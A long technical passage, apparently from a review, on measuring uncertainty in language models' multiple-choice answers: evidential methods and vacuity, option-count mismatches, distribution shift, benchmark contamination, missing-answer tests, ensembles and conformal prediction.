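A mismatch between class counts also affects a result from the distillation study, although that study does not use vacuity. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained student models to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, then compared the models' uncertainty on those reviews with their uncertainty on Yahoo Answers questions, which have ten topic classes. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the expected probabilities.

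The student with a Dirichlet output separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.83 for the student with a softmax output and 0.90 for the teacher. But the highest possible entropy for K classes is log K, which is 0.69 for Amazon's two classes and 2.30 for Yahoo's ten. The Dirichlet student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16, about three times the maximum possible for an Amazon review. Nemani and colleagues note in a figure caption that the Yahoo entropies fall into a different range.

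The prior terms make the problem worse for the Dirichlet student. Suppose a model has evidence of 16 for one class and none for the others. With two classes, the Dirichlet parameters are (17, 1) and the entropy is 0.21. With ten classes, the other nine each have a parameter of 1, so the favoured class has an expected probability of only 0.65 and the entropy is 1.41, which is higher than the maximum possible with two classes. A softmax output with a logit of 16 for one class and 0 for the rest would have an entropy close to zero in both cases.

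Dividing each entropy by its maximum would remove part of the difference. The Dirichlet student's average would then be about 0.94 on Yahoo and 0.14 on Amazon, so it was probably more uncertain about the Yahoo questions. But even after this correction, the example with evidence of 16 gives 0.31 for two classes and 0.61 for ten. We cannot tell from the published AUROC of 1.00 how much of the separation came from unfamiliar content.

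The student's results on other two-class datasets do not have this problem. On YouTube comments, the AUROC was 0.96 for the Dirichlet student and 0.92 for the softmax student, and on SST-2 it was 0.82 and 0.45. So the Dirichlet student's advantage does not depend entirely on the number of classes, but its largest apparent success came from the comparison with the largest difference in class counts.

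### The results that still hold

The calibration results on OpenBookQA are not affected, because both training and testing used the correct four letters. In McNamara's repetitions on Llama3-8B, IB-EDL had a lower calibration error than plain EDL, though by a smaller margin than Li and colleagues had found. In her experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, IB-EDL again had the lower calibration error, 2.7% against 5.0%, while both methods answered 93.8% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly. Plain EDL had a slightly better negative log-likelihood, 0.246 against 0.268.

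McNamara criticizes comparing vacuity between datasets with different numbers of scored options. She does not dispute IB-EDL's usefulness for calibration. Neither that usefulness nor the greater accuracy of models trained on wrong labels depends on comparing vacuities.

Li and colleagues also tested calibration on unfamiliar datasets after fine-tuning Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA. IB-EDL reduced the calibration error from 18.0% to 4.7% on ARC-Challenge, from 9.6% to 5.0% on ARC-Easy, and from 27.9% to 4.5% on CommonsenseQA. Laplace-LoRA did better on ARC-Easy, at 3.0%.

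If this test used the same code for ARC, the unused letter would have lowered the models' confidence there too. In the example with parameters (17, 1, 1, 1), it lowers confidence by 4 percentage points, nearly as much as IB-EDL's calibration error on either half of ARC. Small differences between the evidential methods on ARC are therefore hard to interpret. The large improvement on CommonsenseQA does not have this problem, because calibration uses only that dataset and five is the correct number of options.

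But IB-EDL had another advantage in the calibration test, an optional correction that subtracts a multiple of the predicted spread from each Dirichlet parameter. Li and colleagues set the multiplier to −1 for the harder half of ARC, 3 for the easier half and −5 for CommonsenseQA. A negative multiplier raises the parameters, which makes the model more confident, and a positive one lowers them. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the multiplier based on calibration on training or validation data. All three tests used models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, so the different multipliers suggest that they adjusted the correction to each unfamiliar dataset. A user who does not know which kind of question will arrive could not do this, so IB-EDL's calibration on unfamiliar questions may be worse in practice than these figures suggest.

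## What counts as an unfamiliar question, and what if no option is right?

The CIFAR-10 classifier in the *Evidential Transformation Network* experiments had to sort photographs of house numbers into ten classes of animals and vehicles. High uncertainty was appropriate both because the images looked unlike the training photographs and because none of the classes was correct.

Switching to another question set removes one reason for a model to be uncertain, which is that no option is right. A model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA can answer an ARC question with the same letters, and one of them is correct. The other reason, that the question is unfamiliar, is also weaker, because the model may have read about the same science, or even seen the same question, during pretraining.

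### Detecting a change or coping with it

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the right label available, as when cartoons or sketches of ImageNet objects replace photographs. Semantic shift introduces classes the model has never seen, so it cannot give the right label, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier is shown house numbers. ARC questions resemble the sketches more than the house numbers.

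An image classifier trained on photos of animals should flag a house number as unfamiliar, but it should usually still recognise a sketched dog. Training it to do the first can make it worse at the second. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a separate set of outlier images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

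The same conflict arises with question sets. Suppose a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answers 88% of questions correctly on both that set and the easier half of ARC. If vacuity separated the two sets perfectly (an AUROC of 1), a user who accepted only answers with OpenBookQA-like vacuity would reject every answer from the ARC set, losing 880 right ones for every 120 wrong ones avoided. For this user, an AUROC near 0.5 would be better. McNamara likewise warns that weak separation on ARC does not show that vacuity cannot detect any change.

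Li, Lu and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of those from SNLI. They count this as a failure to detect unfamiliar examples, but whether it is a failure for a user depends on how many of the accepted answers were right.

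### Four changes that benchmarks mix

For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, McNamara suggests calling ARC near out-of-distribution (OOD) and MMLU mathematics far OOD, and asks whether a change from four options to five is another kind, "task OOD". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, domain and task for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds new laws, new tools and adversarial prompts, among others. For lettered questions, it helps to separate four changes.

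| Change | Example for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA | What a good uncertainty score should do |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Easier ARC questions | Stay about the same unless accuracy falls |
| New subject | MMLU mathematics | Rise on questions the model is likely to get wrong and stay low on those it can answer |
| New task format | Five options, or a reading passage before the question | Rise only if the format causes mistakes |
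| Material absent from pretraining | An event after the training text ends | Rise unless the prompt supplies the answer or the model can work it out |

An unfamiliar benchmark can differ from the familiar one in several ways at once. CommonsenseQA differs from OpenBookQA in its questions, subject matter and number of options. Chun and colleagues used RACE as the familiar data and MMLU as the unfamiliar data, which changed the subject matter and removed the reading passages.

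Mathematics questions are also harder as well as being on a new subject, because a model that must answer with a single letter cannot write out its working. Once McNamara had matched the option counts, vacuity detected mathematics questions better than science questions, but this could be due to the subject or the difficulty. An experimenter could test this by comparing only questions that the model answers correctly. If vacuity were still higher for mathematics, the risk of a mistake would not explain the difference.

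*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, uses two further terms. Label shift means that the classes become more or less common. If the classes are answer letters, an experimenter could produce label shift by moving every correct answer to A, and the questions would still require the same knowledge. Concept shift means that the same input acquires a different correct label. A question about the current president has a new answer after an election, but its wording stays the same, so no score computed from the question alone can detect the change.

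Recent work still tests models on unfamiliar questions by switching datasets. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes Llama3-8B on the easier half of ARC and measures its calibration "under distribution shift" on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the harder half of ARC. Both halves of ARC come from the same collection of school science questions, so testing on the harder half mainly changes the difficulty. For images, the paper uses CIFAR photographs with increasing levels of corruption, which provide a scale for the size of the shift. Question sets have no such scale. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the difficulty of defining a natural statistical model of language.

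A score can also rank answers well on each dataset and still fail in use, because the threshold a user chooses on one dataset may not suit another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tested thresholds on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Most methods had an error below 0.05 with thresholds chosen on other TriviaQA questions. The error was largest with thresholds chosen on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

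### What the model met before fine-tuning

An image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 has had no house numbers in its training data, whereas a pretrained language model's fine-tuning data are only a small part of the text it was trained on. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so large that they are very likely to contain any given test example. On this view, changing the dataset only changes how common different kinds of familiar text are. The argument is weaker for recent events and private documents.

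Questions from public benchmarks can be searched for in very large collections of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for such collections, checks up to 1,000 test questions from each benchmark. It splits each question into overlapping passages of 50 characters and counts the question as present if at least 80% of its passages occur somewhere in the collection. The table gives the percentage of questions present in the Pile, an open training set from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a larger set of filtered web pages; and two unfiltered web crawls from early 2025.

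| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| ARC, harder half | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| ARC, easier half | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |

In DCLM-baseline, ARC questions were about twice as common as OpenBookQA questions, although the IB-EDL experiments treated OpenBookQA as familiar and ARC as unfamiliar. In the second 2025 crawl, OpenBookQA questions were more common. Across all the benchmarks in the study, 83% of the questions found in DCLM-baseline appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Meta has not released the training text of Llama3-8B, so these questions could have been in it, but we can't confirm that they were.

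*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested models directly for exposure to test questions. The researchers gave four pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted another test question as leaked if a model wrote it out in full, with all its options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the OpenBookQA test set this way, but only 2.7% of the harder half of ARC and less than 0.1% of the easier half. The other three models reproduced no OpenBookQA questions.

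If someone fine-tuned the ERNIE model on OpenBookQA and compared its vacuity there and on ARC, the difference could reflect memorisation of OpenBookQA more than unfamiliarity with ARC. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6% to 14.2%. A model that reproduces none of the questions may still have seen them, since the leak test detects only exact recall.

Having seen a text in training does not always make a model more accurate on it. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models to classify sentences from medical abstracts as stating direct causation, conditional causation, correlation or no relationship. Half the sentences came from the Pile, and the other half from abstracts published after the models' training. For the six models trained on the Pile, accuracy on the two halves differed by less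 than 1.5 percentage points. The entropy of the answer probabilities differed significantly between the halves for several of these models, but the effects were small.

So uncertainty can change with exposure even when accuracy does not. But these models performed poorly, with accuracies of 18% to 25%, at or below the 25% expected from guessing. A model may also have seen a sentence without seeing its causal class. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about questions that a model can answer.

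*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often word sequences occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of text. The counts alone were weak predictors of false statements, but they added some information to the model's probabilities.

Training a small model from scratch lets an experimenter control what it has seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one on simple machine-written stories with essentially no typing errors, then added errors to a chosen share of the words at test time. The errors were therefore known to be new to the model, and their number could be varied. For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter could invent facts, teach a model half of them, and check whether vacuity is higher on questions about the other half. All the questions could have the same format, subject and number of options.

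### When every option is wrong

The expected probabilities of the options add up to one, so a model must assign some option the highest probability, or all of them the same probability, even if every option is wrong. Vacuity could in principle signal this, since it is high when no option has much evidence.

Suppose a model is asked which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. It gives evidence of 16 to carbon dioxide, 2 to oxygen and none to the others, so its vacuity is 0.18. If argon replaces carbon dioxide, no option is right, but K is still four. The table shows two ways the model might respond to the changed question.

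| Response to the missing answer | Dirichlet parameters: oxygen, argon, nitrogen, helium | Vacuity | Expected probability of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option keeps its own evidence | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The best remaining option gets the evidence | (17, 1, 1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.85 |

If a model's evidence measures how well each option fits the question, high vacuity clearly signals that no option is right. That signal disappears if the evidence instead measures which option is better than the others. Both kinds of model could have had exactly the same loss throughout training, because every training question included a right answer, so the data do not determine which kind results.

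Plain EDL penalizes evidence for wrong options, which gives some reason to expect the first response. But every wrong option in training appeared beside a right one, so the model could keep the penalty low just by finding the best option. The network that Sensoy and colleagues trained on five CIFAR-10 classes did become more uncertain about images from the other five, but that result may not carry over to language models. An image of a cat has no features of a ship, whatever other classes are on the list, while a language model reads all the options together before it assigns evidence to any letter.

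Even a vacuity of 1 could mean either that the model has no information about photosynthesis or that it has enough to rule out all four gases. Subjective logic does not separate these cases, because it treats uncommitted belief as belief that one of the listed classes is true.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

Experiments with ordinary language models suggest that the second response is common. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B labelled 93% of the right answers true but only 44% of the wrong ones false. GPT-4o labelled 95% of the right answers true and 73% of the wrong ones false. A tendency to answer "true" may explain some of this, but the results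 fit the idea that a model can choose the right option without classifying the others as wrong.

In another test, "None of the above" replaced the right answer. Llama 3 8B chose it only 18% of the time and GPT-4o 60% of the time, although both had answered all the original questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%. *None of the Others* (2025) suggests that results can fall below chance because such phrases are common in tests but seldom correct, so a model that relies on learned associations would avoid them.

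Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, also replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in suitable MMLU questions. They tested 28 models, which reasoned in writing before they answered. Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the models' ranking barely changed, so the phrase alone did not cause the problem. The average decline was 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and then notice that it is not among the options.

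Tam and colleagues also measured the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to the letter it chose. Replacing the right answer with "None of the above" lowered this probability by only 0.03 on average, and by at most 0.06 in any subject. The probability was therefore a very weak sign that the right answer had been replaced, perhaps because the model had reasoned its way to a conclusion before choosing a letter.

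If every other option is wrong, "None of the above" is the right answer, so the usual assumption that one option is right still holds. A model that identifies it as the answer should give strong evidence to that letter and have low vacuity. Removing the correct answer without adding a replacement better tests whether vacuity indicates that no option is right.

### Removing the answer altogether

Deleting the labelled answer doesn't always leave only wrong options. If we delete copper from the earlier question about the best conductor, iron becomes the best of the remaining materials. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore used mathematics questions and filtered out those where another option might count as correct, which left 1,118. They then deleted the right option from the ten in each question. They told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no option was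 valid, and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice.

On questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19% and GPT-4.1-nano 46%. Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points made little difference, but the instructions mattered more. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, the rate of wrong choices for Gemini-3.0-Flash rose from 9% to 31%.

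These models were allowed to write out their reasoning. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) required direct answers, which is closer to how evidential models work. For each group of five four-option questions about the same passage, they combined the 20 options into one list and deleted two of the right answers. The model had to match each question to an option or answer "none". For comparison, they also asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" as an option. The table shows how often, in per cent, models answered a question whose right answer was missing and how often they declined one whose right answer was present.

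| Model | Answered wrongly: combined list | Answered wrongly: "none" printed | Declined wrongly: combined list | Declined wrongly: "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7 | 44.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |

The Qwen models almost never answered "none" unless it was a printed option. When it was printed, they missed about half of the faulty questions and began to reject some good ones. The length of the list also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. But it does show that how often a model declines depends heavily on the format, as well as on what the model knows.

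### Would training on faulty questions help?

Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that included "None of the above" as either the right answer or a wrong one. With the better of two training methods, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was a wrong option. The model had partly just learned to choose "None of the above" more often, and had not fully learned when it was right.

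For an evidential model without an explicit null answer, the simplest approach is to include questions with no right option and give every option a label of 0. But the squared-error loss would not teach the model to withhold its evidence. If four options have equal evidence, the loss is

0.25 + 0.75 / (S + 1)

This gets smaller as S grows, so strong evidence for all four wrong options lowers the loss. In plain EDL, the penalty on evidence for wrong answers would outweigh this effect. With that penalty at full weight, the total loss would be lowest at a vacuity of about 0.94, which is close to the desired result.

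With IB-EDL's penalty instead, the total loss would be lowest when every option had evidence of about 16, giving a vacuity of about 0.06. This calculation uses the weight for Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and ignores the random draws. The model would learn to assign strong evidence to every option on questions where no option deserved any, so IB-EDL would need a different loss for those questions.

None of these experiments with missing answers used an evidential model, so the effect of a missing answer on vacuity remains untested. A fair test would start with four-option questions that the model answers correctly whatever the order of the options. The experimenter would delete the right option from one copy of each question and a wrong option from another, then compare the vacuities. Both copies would have three options, so K could not account for any difference in vacuity.

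## What would make the scores comparable across changing options?

Several faults make vacuity hard to compare between questions, and fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, a model can still prefer the letter A when every question has the same number of options, and averaging over orderings does not help when no option is right. Most remedies also need several passes through the model, which gives up the main practical advantage of an evidential method, that it needs only one.

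### Counting the same number of options

The easiest remedy is to score every dataset over the same number of options (K), which for ARC only requires correcting a setting. McNamara advises researchers to report K for each dataset, check it against the number of options in the questions, and treat comparisons between datasets with different K as uninterpretable.

Questions that really have five options are harder to match to four-option questions. McNamara dropped those whose answer is E. An experimenter could instead delete a random wrong option from every five-option prompt, which would keep all the questions but make them slightly easier and require the model to answer them again. Neither approach helps a user whose questions vary in their number of options, but that user could set a separate vacuity threshold for each number, based on familiar questions with that many options.

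Matching is still needed when entropy is divided by log K, because the division corrects only the score's upper limit, and an extra option also changes the probabilities. On the easier half of ARC, the AUROC of IB-EDL's normalised entropy was 0.906 with the unused letter E and 0.595 without it, a drop nearly as large as the one for vacuity.

Using the same prior weight W for every question removes the direct effect of the number of options, K, on vacuity. With a weight of 2, the prior term W/K is 0.5 for four options and 0.4 for five, so the code has to recalculate it for each question. The adjustable term that Chen and colleagues introduced in R-EDL and kept in its successor, Re-EDL, does not change with the number of options.

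Re-EDL also drops two parts of the original loss, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution and the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Chen and colleagues argue that a badly written 3 should produce some evidence for 8, which the penalty suppresses. In a test of Re-EDL on CIFAR-10, removing the penalty raised the average evidence for wrong classes from 0.61 to 31.56, and the score for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 83.7 to 85.5. But the remaining loss depends only on the expected probabilities, so it does not determine the concentration. A fixed prior weight makes the formula consistent across lists of options but does not determine how much evidence a model should give.

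Chen and colleagues tested their method on images and video, and Li and colleagues tested R-EDL, with a constant prior term, on answer letters. Keeping the total weight fixed across option lists of different lengths is still a proposal for language models.

### Removing the effect of the letter

To average over orderings, the experimenter places each option at every letter. For a four-option question, this means running the model on all four rotations of the list and averaging each option's logits. In the earlier example about electrical conduction, the model's letter preference added 1 to the logit at A and subtracted 1 from the logit at D. Over four rotations, each option gains 1 once and loses 1 once, so the changes cancel. The averages are 0.5 for iron, 3 for copper, −1 for rubber and −2 for glass, which give a vacuity of 0.47. These are the same values the model would produce without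 the letter preference.

The letter preference cancels completely only if its effects on the letters add up to zero. If the model adds 1 to the logit at A and nothing elsewhere, every average logit rises by 0.25 with four options, which adds evidence and lowers the vacuity to 0.45. With five options the rise would be 0.20, so part of the preference's effect would still depend on the number of options.

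Averaging over all 24 orderings of four options makes each option's score independent of the original order. Averaging over only the four rotations guarantees the same scores only for original orders that are rotations of each other, because rotating keeps the options in the same cyclic sequence. The reported speed for Llama3-8B with IB-EDL is 68 questions per second. Four rotations would reduce that to 17, and all 24 orderings would reduce it to fewer than 3. A five-option question has 120 orderings, which would reduce the speed to about one question every two seconds. Averaging also hides disagreement between orderings, which can indicate that the model does not know the answer, so the spread is worth keeping alongside the mean.

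Scoring the text of each option also avoids letter effects. The experimenter computes the probability that the model would write "copper" after the question, then does the same for "iron" and the other options. If the prompt omits the list of options, adding "wood" as an option cannot change the score for "copper".

Without the list of options, a model cannot properly answer a question about which of several materials conducts best, and copper's score could not change when silver was added. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. A one-token option with a probability of 0.2 beats a four-token option whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6, because the product of the four is 0.13. Averaging per token would reverse that ranking. An evidential method would also need a new function, fitted by training, to turn these probabilities into evidence. The IB-EDL experiments neither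 score the option text nor average over orderings, so both remain proposals for evidential scores.

### Allowing every option to be wrong

A single Dirichlet distribution over the options represents belief about which of them is right. To represent the possibility that none is, a model could give each option its own opinion. Gao and colleagues describe the binomial opinion, the form that subjective logic uses for a question with two possible outcomes, such as true and false. Suppose a model has evidence r that an option is right and evidence s that it is wrong. With a prior weight of 2, its opinion is

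belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In the earlier photosynthesis question without carbon dioxide, a model that had learned the subject could give every gas an r of 0 and an s of 8, which makes its disbelief in each gas 0.8 and its uncertainty 0.2. A model that had learned nothing about the subject would give every gas an r and s of 0, which makes its uncertainty 1. The usual Dirichlet output could give a vacuity of 1 for both models. The formulas for the separate opinions also do not contain K.

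This approach requires a model to judge options one at a time, which ordinary language models did poorly in the earlier true-or-false tests. Training on labelled options might help, but each question has one true option and K − 1 false ones, so longer lists would make "false" more common in the training data. Some options also can't be judged true or false on their own. For example, copper is the right answer to "Which of these metals is the best conductor?" only if silver is not on the list.

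A simpler change is to keep one Dirichlet distribution and add a null state, meaning that the right answer is not on the list. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) does this for mathematics problems without printed options. It asks a model each problem five times, with prompts that encourage anything from caution to high confidence. Each reply contains an answer and a stated confidence. The distinct answers form a candidate list, A, whose length varies by problem.

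The method first corrects the stated confidences, using a curve that it fits to labelled problems. The corrected confidence of reply ℓ, written c_ℓ, then counts as evidence for the answer in that reply, while any lack of confidence counts towards the null state:

α(answer) = η/(|A| + 1) + Σ w_ℓ c_ℓ, summed over the replies with that answer

α(null) = η/(|A| + 1) + β + γ Σ w_ℓ (1 − c_ℓ), summed over all five replies

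Here η is the total prior weight, which the method divides equally among the candidates and the null state. The method learns η, β, γ and the weight w_ℓ of each prompt during training, where β and γ control the null state. The training target is the right answer if it is on the list and the null state otherwise.

For example, let η be 3, every w_ℓ 1, β 0 and γ 0.5. Three replies answer 42, with corrected confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two answer 48, with corrected confidences of 0.4 and 0.2. The parameters are 3.4 for 42, 1.6 for 48 and 2.0 for the null state, so 42 has a probability of 0.49. If the last reply had been 45 instead of 48, the list would have three candidates, but the parameters would still add up to 7. The probability of 42 would fall to 0.45 because its share of the prior weight would be smaller. The null state's probability would also fall, from 0.29 to 0.25, even though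 the replies would disagree more.

In its last step, DirEAG recalibrates the probability of the chosen answer using a curve fitted to other labelled problems. Xu and colleagues tested the method with three models of seven to nine billion parameters on three sets of arithmetic problems. It had a lower calibration error than all six alternatives in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where simple agreement between sampled answers had a calibration error of 1.7%, compared with 2.8% for DirEAG, and was also more accurate.

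Most of the good calibration comes from the final recalibration step. Without it, the calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K was 42.8%. A simpler version that kept this step but counted the replies and ignored their stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the full method in four of the nine combinations.

The null state's average probability was higher when the right answer was missing from the candidates than when the final answer was correct. That comparison omits problems where the method chose a wrong answer although the right one was on the list, so it does not show whether the null state detects missing answers or mistakes in general. The experiments tested lists of varying length, but the model produced those lists itself, so applying the method to a question's printed options would be new.

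Methods that sample free-text answers have a related problem, because the sample may miss plausible answers. Suppose a model gives "copper" a probability of 0.3 and "iron" 0.1, and the sample contains no other answers. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one gives 0.75 and 0.25, which hides the 0.6 the model gave to other answers. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence theory to represent the unseen answers as total ignorance and relationships in meaning between the observed answers as partial ignorance. It reports significantly better uncertainty estimates.

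For a lettered question, the total probability of all tokens other than the listed letters is the nearest equivalent to an unseen answer, and IB-EDL discards it. Keeping it might help detect faulty questions. But the prompt's format makes a letter likely even when every option is wrong, so this probability could be too small to reveal the fault.

### Measuring disagreement between models

Evidence from a single model has no fixed scale, because the training settings determine its level. Disagreement between several fine-tuned models is easier to interpret, because it shows how much the answer depends on choices that are not fixed by the training data, such as the random starting weights.

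LoRA reduces the memory such an ensemble needs, because its members share one frozen model and differ only in small added matrices called adapters. Five adapters for Llama2-7B add less than 0.5% to its size. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) found that these ensembles consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. The model still has to process the question once with each adapter, so an answer takes more computation than with a single model.

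Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, measure disagreement among adapters by mutual information, using the adapters' probabilities instead of draws from a Dirichlet distribution. Suppose three of five adapters are certain the answer is copper and two are certain it is iron. The average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. The mutual information is also 0.67, because each adapter's own entropy is zero. If all five adapters instead give copper 0.6 and iron 0.4, the averages are the same, but the mutual information is zero because the adapters agree.

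Mutual information can be low even when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. Balabanov and Linander give the example of the square root of 123456789, which a language model may be unable to calculate however much it trains. All the adapters could be equally unsure, and the measure would then count their shared inability as ambiguity in the question. Adapters may also share a mistake inherited from the frozen model.

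The study tested Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA and two groups of MMLU subjects, computing both measures over the whole vocabulary to keep the formal number of classes constant. But a model that has learned the format gives almost all its probability to the printed option letters, so its entropy can reach only about log 5 on CommonsenseQA and log 4 on MMLU. Comparisons between these datasets therefore still depend partly on the number of options.

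Laplace-LoRA estimates the disagreement from one trained adapter. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the adapter's weights move away from their trained values, then builds a Gaussian distribution over the weights that is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it hardly changes. The spread of plausible weights produces a spread of predictions. In the earlier results for Llama3-8B, Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning but far slower. Balabanov and Linander think ensembles usually represent the range of plausible models more accurately.

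An ensemble can also supply a Dirichlet distribution without evidential training. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, choose the distribution whose means and variances match those of the models' softmax probabilities. For a class with mean probability m and variance v, the Dirichlet formula gives

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

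If the models give copper an average probability of 0.9, the concentration S is 35 when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. S therefore measures how much the models agree, and an extra option with almost no probability hardly affects it. The usual formula for vacuity, K/S, doesn't work here because the method adds no prior term of one for each option. In the second case K/S would be 3.2, and a share of belief cannot exceed 1. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki instead rank predictions by the total variance of the distribution. They illustrate the method on images, and applying it to answer letters is still a proposal.

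### Keeping the range of probabilities

Kudukkil Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, keep the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each answer. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds every other answer's highest. Otherwise it returns every answer that no other answer beats in this way. "Credal" comes from "credal set", a term for a set of plausible probability distributions.

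Suppose three adapters give copper probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and iron 0.03, 0.08 and 0.28. Copper's lowest probability, 0.70, exceeds iron's highest, 0.28, so the model returns copper. If silver is added to the options, the adapters might give silver 0.90, 0.55 and 0.30, and copper 0.07, 0.42 and 0.65. These ranges overlap, so the model returns both. Adding wood instead, at 0.01 from each adapter, would leave the original decision unchanged. The rule compares answers within one question and does not use K.

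Kudukkil Manchingal and colleagues tested the rule with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the context, the models committed 65% to 71% of the time, down from 87% to 92%. This is evidence that disagreement responds to bad information. But the multiple-choice datasets were OpenBookQA and the harder half of ARC, which nearly always have four options, so the experiments did not test the effect of changing the number of options.

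The rule has no threshold to adjust, but changing the number and variety of adapters has an effect similar to adjusting one. The researchers varied the adapters' ranks, learning rates, training samples and positions in the model. Adding an adapter can widen the ranges and enlarge the set of answers but can never shrink either, so results are comparable only between ensembles of the same size.

### Sets of options with a stated coverage rate

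Conformal prediction also returns a set of options, but it controls how often the set contains the right one. It works with any score for the options, even a badly calibrated one. The experimenter takes n labelled questions that the model did not train on and, for each, computes 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. If the set should contain the right option for 90% of new questions, the experimenter sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold for including an option.

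With 99 questions, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If it is 0.95, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.05. The guarantee holds when the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, because its value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking and so has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the threshold.

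The coverage guarantee holds for a mixture of four-option and five-option questions if the calibration questions have the same mixture as the questions the threshold is later used on, but it applies only to the mixture as a whole. If 80% of the questions have four options and 20% have five, coverage could be 92% on the first group and 82% on the second and still average 90%. If the experimenter calibrates on four-option questions and then uses the threshold on five-option ones, the guarantee no longer applies. Coverage would probably fall, because the extra option takes some probability away from the right one.

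A separate threshold for each number of options restores the guarantee within each group if each group has enough questions. Only 15 of ARC's 7,787 questions have five options. With 15 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the largest of the 15 values, so one badly answered question could make every set very large.

A set of all the options always contains the right answer if there is one, so coverage alone does not make a set useful. Questions with no right option also lower coverage. If they make up 10% of the total and the sets cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 81%. An empty set is not a reliable warning that the right answer is missing. If a set includes only options with a probability of at least 0.22, five equally likely options produce an empty set, but four options never do, because at least one must have a probability of 0.25 or more.

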